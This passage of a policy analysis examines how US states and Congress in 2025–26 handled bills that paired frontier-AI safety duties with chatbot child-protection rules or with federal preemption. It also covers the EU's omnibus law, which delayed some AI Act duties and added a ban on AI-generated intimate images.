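| Connecticut SB 5 | Light frontier duty, chatbot rules, employment rules, support for innovation | Broad AI package | Democratic sponsor; governor accepted a compromise | Passed and signed |
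| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier duties, including yearly audits | Its own bill | OpenAI and Anthropic for | Passed by a wide margin; governor said he would sign |
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Chatbot rules | Joined to a farm-data bill, LB 525 | Google and business groups for | 49–0; signed |
| Utah HB 438 | Companion chatbot rules | Its own bill | Same sponsor as HB 286 | House 68–1; failed in the Senate, 12–15 |
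| Tennessee SB 1700 | Limits on chatbots for minors | Its own bill | Democratic sponsors | Became a study |

The four joined bills were related, so they are not independent tests. Tennessee's and Illinois's had the same title, and Utah's and Nebraska's defined the main risks in nearly the same words. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, promoted the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee. A flaw in the shared design, or one powerful opponent of it, could have hurt all four.

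### Utah: two plans and a one-sentence memo

Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of HB 286, is a former technology sales manager at Google. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that the death of Adam Raine inspired him. Raine was a 16-year-old Californian whose family has sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot encouraged his suicide.

The bill's two plans would have applied only to the largest AI developers, those that had trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Under the Utah Legislature's text, the public safety plan would have covered the risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers would have had to explain how they tested their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a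 biological weapon, and what they did about them.

The same company would have needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that children were likely to use. This plan covered chatbot behaviour that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a child's death, injury or severe distress. A company that ran a popular companion chatbot but had never trained a frontier model would have needed neither plan.

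The two plans would have shared an enforcement system. One state office would have received reports of both kinds of incident within 15 days, and one account would have paid for enforcing both. Fines could have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Sharing enforcement in this way can make a frontier duty more acceptable once a child-safety rule exists, but the full House never voted on the bill.

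The backers gave similar reasons for regulating both harms. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group, said social media had shown that families couldn't trust technology companies to protect them voluntarily. Fiefia told a House committee that he was asking companies only to explain how they would keep children and the public safe, and to report incidents. These arguments are about transparency rather than votes, but sponsors would probably argue this way in public whatever they privately hoped to gain from the pairing.

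The bill's announcement, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, cited a survey in which 90 percent of Utah voters supported requiring developers to adopt safety protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". Because the question combined the two subjects, the survey can't show how many voters wanted the frontier duties. The figure also comes from the bill's supporters.

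On 27 January the committee recommended the bill 8–0, with two members not voting, according to its chair, Hawkins (2026). On 5 February the House "circled" it, which put it on hold. A week later, the White House said in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", but named no provision it disliked. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked.

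Fiefia also had a separate companion chatbot bill, HB 438, which would have required hourly reminders to children that they were not talking to a person and barred chatbots from promoting suicide or self-harm to them. House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters he could understand some of the White House's concerns about HB 286 but would "for sure" move ahead with the chatbot bill (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). House leaders could therefore support a child-safety measure without accepting the frontier duty, and a joined bill gives its sponsor little leverage when legislators can pass the popular part separately.

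On 3 March the House sent HB 286 back to the Rules Committee. Three days later the House struck the enacting clause, the words that give a bill legal force, and filed the bill with the session's other failed bills. The Utah Legislature's list of actions shows that the bill never left the House and includes no withdrawal by Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says instead that the bill died in the Senate. It may say this because the White House had written to the Senate majority leader.

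In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the White House memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill. Her claim is harder to judge because the House had already put the bill on hold a week before the memo. Officials may have objected privately before writing it, or the first delay may have had another cause. The memo probably made the bill much harder to revive, but nobody can know whether it would otherwise have passed.

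Pairing the frontier duty with child protection brought it some sympathetic allies. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who have lost children to online harms, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders asking them to advance HB 286. The group could speak from experience about the bill's child-safety half, but its letter did not get the bill a vote.

The chatbot bill failed too. It passed the House 68–1 but lost 12–15 in the Senate on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026). So HB 286 was not a clear case of attaching a contested duty to a child-safety measure that was certain to pass. Governor Spencer Cox listed the chatbot bill's defeat among his frustrations and hoped the bill would return the next session, according to PBS Utah's *What’s Next for Bills That Didn’t Pass the Legislature* (2026). He was much less enthusiastic about frontier rules, and said some bills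 "even here" had tried to stifle innovation.

Fiefia has since won a state Senate seat, after beating a sitting Republican senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. In late November it was still unclear whether he would file another frontier bill in 2027.

### Tennessee and Nebraska: cutting the bills back to chatbots

In Tennessee, Republican sponsors Ken Yager and Jason Zachary presented their bill as protection for children and families, according to UCBJ's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*. House committees and a subcommittee approved it 7–0, 20–0 and 11–0.

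The White House then intervened. On 7 April, Yager told a Senate committee that a phone call that morning had led to an amendment deleting parts of the bill. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he explained that the bill no longer regulated companies just for being frontier developers and now regulated "only chatbots."

Accounts of the amended bill conflict. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026), published the following week, describes a bill that still required plans for catastrophic risks but defined those risks more narrowly. In this account, the bill also required companies to publish summaries of their safety practices instead of full internal documents.

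On 16 April the House adopted a further amendment and passed the bill 94–0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The vote doesn't necessarily show support for joining the two subjects, because the frontier duties may already have been gone or much weaker. The Senate had also sent its own version back to committee the day before, so House members may have doubted that the bill would become law. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate version as dead on 24 April.

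Technology companies' trade associations had also opposed the bill. CCIA's letter of 10 April, *HB 1898* (2026), asked the legislature to reject it. NetChoice tried to use the pairing of child protection and frontier duties against the bill. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, with an exception for child safety. NetChoice argued that the bill's public safety plans and catastrophic risk disclosures fell well outside that exception, so Tennessee could face a federal lawsuit.

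Doris had told a state advisory council that the bill did qualify, because it was about child safety and transparency and did not tell developers how to build their models. Both sides recognised that child protection might shield a frontier duty from federal opposition, but they disagreed about how much it could cover. An exception for child safety makes it easy for legislators to keep the child safety half of a joined bill and drop the frontier half.

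Tennessee's separate chatbot bills did only slightly better. Two of them became requests for studies by TACIR, a state research commission, according to its *Research Plan* (2026). One of these, SB 1700, would originally have kept chatbots that could encourage self-harm away from minors. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee SB 1700 CHAT Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill unanimously, but wrongly describes it as still regulating chatbots. The only chatbot rule to pass bars chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. TACIR plans to finish its first study, which could lead to new bills, in January 2027.

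The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) tied the two subjects together more closely by calling for a single "public safety and child protection plan". Its child-safety half also covered chatbot providers with as little as $25 million in annual revenue, even if they had not trained a frontier model. The committee statement records a 7–0 vote and no opposing witnesses. The attorney general's office, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference supported the bill.

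Despite this broad support, the bill lost its frontier provisions. White House officials spoke to Nebraska legislators as well, and the remaining text covered only chatbots. The two subjects were still easy to separate after being put in one plan, because different paragraphs listed the duties of frontier developers and chatbot providers.

The chatbot law that Nebraska eventually passed came from another bill, LB 1185. Google, the Greater Omaha Chamber and a technology industry group testified for it, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026). Legislators then added its provisions to LB 525, a farm-data privacy bill that Senator Jacobson had introduced at the governor's request. The combined bill passed 49–0 on 10 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026), and the governor approved it four days later.

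Nebraska passed child protection in a package bill, but paired it with farm-data privacy instead of frontier safety. Once companies and the governor were willing to back a chatbot rule, the rule's supporters had little reason to bargain with people who wanted frontier duties.

### Illinois: the joined bill stalls and the frontier bill passes

Illinois is the closest comparison because its legislature considered a joined bill and a frontier-only bill in the same session. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the joined bill, SB 3261, on 3 February. It would require a public safety and child protection plan, an incident reporting system, whistleblower protections and outside audits of large frontier developers (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). On 18 February it went to a subcommittee on AI and social media, where it stalled.

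In May the legislature instead passed SB 315, which dealt only with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Legislators approved it "overwhelmingly", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. It requires developers to manage severe risks, secure their systems and publish reports before releasing new models. It was the first such bill to pass a state legislature that required yearly outside audits. Supporters of the California and New York frontier laws had wanted audits too, but neither state kept them in the final law.

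A bill's list of actions doesn't show why a committee didn't act on it, so any explanation of SB 3261's failure is an inference. Both bills included audits, so the audits can't be the whole explanation. A more obvious difference is that only SB 3261 had child-safety provisions. Without them, SB 315 closely matched the laws in California and New York, which mattered to OpenAI. After a late "change of heart", in MultiState's words, the company backed SB 315 as part of what it calls "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws create a national standard in practice.

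Adding child protection plans would have made Illinois's law less like the other two and given chatbot companies a reason to lobby on the bill. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) reports that Anthropic also supported SB 315, so two of the companies the bill would regulate were asking for its passage.

This support casts some doubt on the legislator's assumption that developers will fight her frontier duty. The Utah bill's backers pointed out that most AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, so a law requiring such plans may add little to what they already plan to do. A strict chatbot rule could be more expensive, especially for a company with millions of young users. But Google's support for Nebraska's chatbot bill shows that companies do not resist every child-safety rule.

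The sponsors also argued publicly for SB 315 on narrower grounds than those given for the joined bills. Representative Daniel Didech said the bill would protect against "some of the worst catastrophic risks". He would have preferred a federal law but thought AI was developing too quickly for states to wait. Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign the bill.

Most of SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. The delay gives developers and audit firms time to prepare, which may have made the audit requirement easier to accept. It also gives opponents more than a year to attack the requirement before it has organised defenders.

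### Connecticut: a light duty in a broad package

Connecticut passed a package, SB 5, that covers both child protection and frontier duties. It restricts AI companions for minors, requires employers to disclose when automated systems play a large part in employment decisions, and clarifies that anti-discrimination law applies to these systems. It also supports workforce training and sets up a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test new products under relaxed rules.

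The frontier duty is modest by comparison. Developers must give employees a way to report dangers anonymously, and must regularly update company leaders on what they are doing about those reports. This information can stay inside the company, so the duty exposes a developer to much less scrutiny than a public safety plan or an outside audit would.

The package was a compromise after three years of argument. Its main author, Senator James Maroney, had nearly passed a different AI framework in 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. SB 5 combined the new restrictions with innovation programmes the governor could support. Maroney called the law "a start" and said he wanted to do more.

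SB 5 is the best example of a frontier duty passing beside child protection, but the duty may have been modest enough to pass on its own. Employees' reporting channels are easier to defend than a requirement to publish safety tests, and the other parts of the bill gave legislators many reasons to vote yes. The case does not show that the chatbot rules helped the frontier duty pass, or that they could have helped a stricter one pass.

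### California and New York: both subjects, in different laws

Supporters of frontier duties can also pursue child protection at the same time through a separate bill. In 2025, California passed SB 53 on frontier models and SB 243 on companion chatbots. Supporters of one law did not have to win a vote on the other, and a chatbot company's objections to SB 243 gave it no reason to oppose SB 53.

New York also passed its frontier law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the condition that legislators amend it to be nearly identical to California's (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*). The state's new online-safety rules for children came later, in the 2026–27 budget. Under these rules, AI companions are off by default for minors on covered platforms.

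New York put its child-safety rules, which already had their own sponsor and bill, into the budget, the most powerful vehicle a state legislature has. The frontier duties had to pass outside it. Legislators who plan a joined bill usually assume that child protection will attract the votes the contested duty needs, but in New York the popular measure was the one attached to a larger bill.

### Party, pressure, companies and strength

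The next table groups the outcomes by party control and by whether the frontier duty shared a bill with child-safety rules.

| | Joined with child-safety rules | Frontier duty in its own bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic states | Illinois's joined bill stalled; Connecticut passed a light duty | California, New York and Illinois passed stronger duties |
| Republican states | Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska passed no frontier duty | No case among these bills |

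Keeping the frontier duty separate looks better, but the lack of a frontier-only bill in a Republican state is a serious gap in the evidence. The failures in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska could be due to joining the two subjects, to party control or to something else that happened mainly in Republican states. Separate bills that passed are also easier to notice than those that failed. Massachusetts and Michigan considered frontier bills too, and neither had enacted one when Illinois acted.

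Party loyalty alone does not explain the failures. Republicans sponsored all three bills and supported them in unanimous committee votes. In March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to object to officials pressuring their colleagues in Utah and elsewhere. Republican legislators in these states were often willing to regulate frontier models until doing so meant publicly disagreeing with a Republican White House.

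Federal pressure fits the timing and content of the changes better. In Tennessee and Nebraska, the amendments that followed White House contact removed or narrowed the frontier duties and kept rules for chatbots. In Florida, the House Speaker shared the White House's view of state AI laws and refused to bring up a broader AI bill that the Senate had passed and Governor Ron DeSantis supported. But Republicans led all of these states, so the effect of the pressure can't be separated from that of party control. In Utah, the earlier hold means there may have been another cause.

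This kind of pressure would probably have hurt a frontier-only bill too. Joining the frontier duty to child protection did not stop the White House from objecting, but it may have made a compromise easier by leaving legislators something popular to pass. The legislator could still claim to have acted on AI after losing the part of her bill she found hardest to pass.

Company support also matches several outcomes. OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315, and Google backed Nebraska's chatbot bill, while trade associations opposed Tennessee's joined bill. However, companies may support a bill once they expect it to pass, hoping to influence the details. OpenAI's late endorsement in Illinois could have changed votes or followed them. The committee votes in Utah and Nebraska show that a joined bill could make early progress without such endorsements.

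The strength of the duty explains these outcomes less well. Connecticut's light requirement passed, but so did Illinois's yearly audits, and Utah's bill failed even though it required no such audits. A duty's cost to the companies it covers depends partly on what they already do and on whether other states require the same thing.

Support for child protection, the popular half of these packages, varies by state and even between chambers. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Idaho and Nebraska as well as Oregon and Washington among the states that had enacted companion-chatbot rules. Yet Utah's Senate rejected a chatbot bill that the House had passed with only one vote against, and Tennessee reduced two of its bills to studies. A sponsor who expects child protection to help pass a frontier duty should first check that the child-safety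 measure has the votes in both chambers.

### Laws too young to show what lasts

California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, and most of Illinois's requirements start a year later. Even if researchers could follow all three states' frontier laws for a full year, they would learn very little about durability, because a year without changes would be likely whether each law's annual chance of being changed was 3 percent or 4.5 percent. If the laws' fates were independent, the chance that all three would remain unchanged is about 91 percent at the lower rate and about 87 percent at the higher one.

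New York has already amended the RAISE Act, but only to complete the bargain that let it become law, since Hochul had demanded the change before she signed it. Colorado is a clearer warning that AI laws may not last, because legislators there have already replaced the broad AI law they passed in 2024.

The joined bills in Utah, Tennessee, Nebraska and Illinois did not become law, so they can't show whether joining a frontier duty to child protection rules protects it from repeal. Connecticut's SB 5 comes closest to a test. If a later legislature removes the reporting channels for frontier developers' employees but keeps the restrictions on AI companions, that would be evidence that the popular restrictions gave the channels little protection. If the channels last for decades, it may only mean that no developer thought seeking their repeal was worth the effort.

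## Federal and European AI packages

Congress can preempt a frontier duty after a state passes it. Since 2025, White House officials and Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. A standalone preemption bill would need some Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so supporters have used the same tactics as the legislator with the AI bill, attaching preemption to must-pass bills and offering it alongside popular protections for children.

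### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their main budget bill, which also contained large tax cuts. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she had not known the ban was in it and would have voted no if she had. The House passed the bill 215–214, so a no vote from her would have defeated it.

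The budget bill went through reconciliation, a process that avoids the filibuster but allows only measures that affect the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

At the end of June, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican known for her work on children's online safety. It cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But to be exempt, a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics said companies could use that condition against almost any child-safety law.

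Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later. She said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Cruz himself voted to remove it. Without the compromise the ban was going to lose, so its remaining supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it. The count therefore overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle.

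The Senate's rules made a large difference. Senators can offer amendments freely before the final vote on a reconciliation bill, so opponents could force a separate vote on the ban, whereas House members had faced a single vote on the whole package. Removing the ban also did not endanger the tax cuts, which the Senate passed later that day by 51 votes to 50.

The child-safety exceptions could have worked if Blackburn had accepted them. They would have given child-safety groups less reason to fight the ban, which would still have blocked the frontier AI bills then moving through California and New York.

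### Attempts to use the defence bill

Republicans tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in opposition and mentioned chatbots' conversations with children (Kelley Drye, *State AGs Push Back Again Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*). The popular cause of protecting children helped protect every state AI law, including the frontier duties, because the proposal threatened them all together.

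Republican leaders left preemption out of the final defence bill in December 2025. Days later Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. Besides setting up the task force, the order asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

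The next defence bill was still unfinished at the start of December 2026. The House passed its version 216–212 in July, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Negotiators were still working on a final text on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*).

This time the main AI measure proposed for the bill was a limit on selling advanced chips to China. A proposed Senate amendment included such a limit, but the House version had nothing comparable (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both wanted chip restrictions in the final bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A House committee had also approved a related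 chip bill 42–2 in January.

Congressional staff told Reynolds and Hanson that leaders look for this kind of agreement before adding a measure to a must-pass bill, but neither preemption nor a duty to publish safety plans had it.

### Online safety laws in return for preemption

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating with key senators to block state AI laws for three years in return for three online-safety measures, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The measures were KOSA, a requirement that websites check users' ages, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people legal control over AI copies of their voices and likenesses.

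Blackburn led work on the text. A year earlier, she had said that protections for children should come before preemption, and the White House was now offering both together.

KOSA suited this kind of bargain because it was popular but stalled. The Senate had approved a version 91–3 in 2024, but House leaders never put it to a vote. If the White House could persuade them to let it through, the deal would be a logroll in Gilbert's sense.

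Free-speech groups objected to the offer. Many had opposed age checks and KOSA for years because they feared that adults would have to identify themselves online and that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid trouble. So the measures meant to win votes for preemption also drew opposition from groups that might otherwise have been less involved.

State attorneys general liked part of the offer. In February, forty of them had urged Congress to pass the Senate's version of KOSA, partly because it would let states keep and pass similar protections of their own (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of Attorneys General Urges Congress*, 2026). Pairing the bill with preemption would remove some of what they valued in it.

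The trade had not become law by the end of November. According to Broadband Breakfast, the main attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute.

As in the earlier example with three blocs, a federal chatbot rule is worth trading for only if the alternative is no rule. A member of Congress whose state already has a strong chatbot law might gain nothing from a federal one, and would lose if a weaker federal law replaced the state's.

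### Why attorneys general opposed the KIDS Act

Attorneys general had raised this problem a few weeks before the White House offer, in a dispute over the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757). The bill would require platforms to turn off addictive feeds for minors by default, use age checks to keep them from seeing "mature content" and give parents monitoring tools, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Bipartisan AG Group Opposes Federal KIDS Act for Curtailing Authority* (2026).

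On 26 May, 44 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject the bill. It would override conflicting state laws on four subjects listed in their letter: online obscenity, harms to children, gaming platforms and AI chatbots (National Association of Attorneys General, 2026).

The attorneys general thought states would be giving up these laws for very little. They made several specific complaints:

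- The online-safety part expressly avoids creating a duty of care, which is the central feature of KOSA.
- Companies could still carry out some market and product research on minors.
- The chatbot rules exclude chat functions that are "incidental" to a platform's "primary purpose". The attorneys general called this a "gaping enforcement loophole".
- States could help enforce the federal law, but the federal government could step into any of their cases.

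The attorneys general also had their own powers to protect, since many were already suing technology companies under state law. Still, the letter is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint, because its signers included the Republican attorneys general of Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, states where the White House had opposed AI package bills that year.

The KIDS Act is presented as child protection, but it could weaken the legislator's chatbot rule, the popular half of her bill. It would do less damage to her safety plan requirement, because its preemption covers chatbots and not the risks of frontier models.

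### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Other members of Congress were trying to pair preemption with frontier duties. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Seven weeks later they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
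| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects | Frontier safety, effects on workers, sharing of cyber-threat information and other AI programmes | Frontier safety |
| Main duties on developers | Public safety frameworks, audits, whistleblower protection | Public safety frameworks, audits, incident reports |
| State laws it would override | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | "New substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
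| State laws it would leave alone | Laws on using or deploying AI models | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, rules on state purchasing |

The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have "federalized" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, in the words of a document from Trahan's office. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal standards instead of their own states' laws.

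The draft would also have overridden state laws that had little to do with catastrophic risk, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

Several groups that wanted stricter AI rules criticized this bargain. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing state minimum into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little in return for preemption. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court, Broadband Breakfast reports.

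Trahan and Obernolte responded by covering fewer subjects and narrowing the preemption. The FRONTIER Act updates the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department, according to a statement from Trahan's office on the press-release archive Capitol Releases. The sponsors dropped the draft's workforce measures and its extension of a cybersecurity law through 2035. Congress had struggled to renew that law, partly because of a dispute over the government's cybersecurity agency, so keeping the extension could have brought the same dispute into the AI debate.

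A narrower bill also risks less if its talks fail. Canada's AI bill, for instance, died inside a larger privacy bill in January 2025.

The frontier duties remained substantial. The largest developers would need continuing assessments by licensed outside organisations, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The new version also won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in another statement on Capitol Releases. Trahan's office selected these endorsements, so they don't show how most critics reacted.

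For the legislator's AI bill, the exception for minors matters most. If the FRONTIER Act became law as introduced, her chatbot rule would probably survive, but her safety plan requirement would be at risk. The act would split Utah's HB 286 in the same way, and that bill's sponsor plans to reintroduce it. A state could argue that a combined plan for public safety and child protection falls entirely within the exception, but a court could easily examine each duty separately.

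Like the exceptions that Cruz offered in 2025, this one could also divide child-safety groups from supporters of frontier duties.

The FRONTIER Act moved slowly even without the other subjects. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. By mid-September, Congress had essentially lost its chance to pass an AI law before the midterm elections, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members of Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

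### Letting stricter state laws stand

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with *floor preemption*, which means that federal law sets a minimum and overrides weaker state rules, but states may enforce stricter ones. The legislator could keep her safety plan requirement if it was stricter than the federal law.

The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Lau and colleagues describe a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

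A floor gives technology companies much less than the original clause. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, said on 1 December that the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach". Butler, on the same panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of eliminating them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

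Their disagreement shows why this trade is hard to complete. Companies that want one set of rules might accept federal audits if they no longer had to follow different state laws. Under floor preemption, stricter state laws would remain, and companies would have to comply with both. This makes the bill more attractive to supporters of frontier duties but removes much of what the other side was supposed to gain.

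Disputes could also arise over which law is stricter. For example, a state might require audits less often than the federal law does but require each audit to cover more risks. Congress would need to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or duty by duty, and who should compare them.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues give the new margins as at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. An exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show how many voters cared about frontier duties.

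From January, Democrats will lead the committees and decide which bills reach the floor, so they can keep a preemption bill from getting a vote. They will have less control over a must-pass bill, because Republicans can still demand preemption in return for their votes or Trump's signature.

Passing a frontier duty will remain difficult. Even if every Senate Democrat supported it, overcoming a filibuster would take four Republican votes. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican votes in the Senate and about 31 in the House if everyone voted. The FRONTIER Act will also expire with the current Congress in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

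Democrats have not agreed on how to organise the work either. Some want a new committee to bring the different parts of AI policy together, while several incoming committee leaders want to protect their own panels' authority. The choice could affect whether the next proposal is another broad package or separate bills.

Any AI law from the new Congress would pass under divided government. Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress was more likely to amend laws passed under those conditions, so a compromise that preempts state AI laws may not be permanent. But even a few years of preemption could do lasting damage, because states might let their enforcement offices close and companies might stop preparing for state audits.

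### A ban on faked intimate images and a delay in Europe

In 2026, the European Union used one bill to both loosen and tighten its AI rules. Its 2024 AI Act had set strict duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. The first of these duties were to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards companies would use to meet them were not ready.

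In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed delaying the duties as part of an omnibus bill. Its proposal did not include a ban on AI-generated intimate images. Support for a ban grew after a scandal in January 2026 over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had been using Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children.

National governments in the Council and members of the European Parliament both added a ban. The Council included one in the negotiating position it adopted on 13 March. Two parliamentary committees backed a similar ban on 18 March, and the full Parliament approved its position on 26 March. Negotiators reached a deal in May, and the law entered into force in July.

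| Rule | Original start date | Start date under the omnibus law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | none | December 2026 |

There is little sign that the ban won the votes needed for the delay. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Without the ban, 250 supporters could have switched to voting no and the position would still have passed, 319–295. The Council and Parliament also had a strong reason to agree before August, because the duties would otherwise have started without the standards.

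Parliament never held a final vote on the delay alone, so the ban's exact effect is unknown. The ban may have made the bill easier to defend for members who disliked weakening the AI Act. The popular ban may also have become law faster because it was in the same bill as the unpopular delay, which had a deadline. Kardasheva's research on urgent EU proposals makes this plausible, since it found that Parliament often gained concessions when governments were in a hurry.

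The omnibus did not delay the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. These rules require providers to assess serious risks and report incidents, among other duties.
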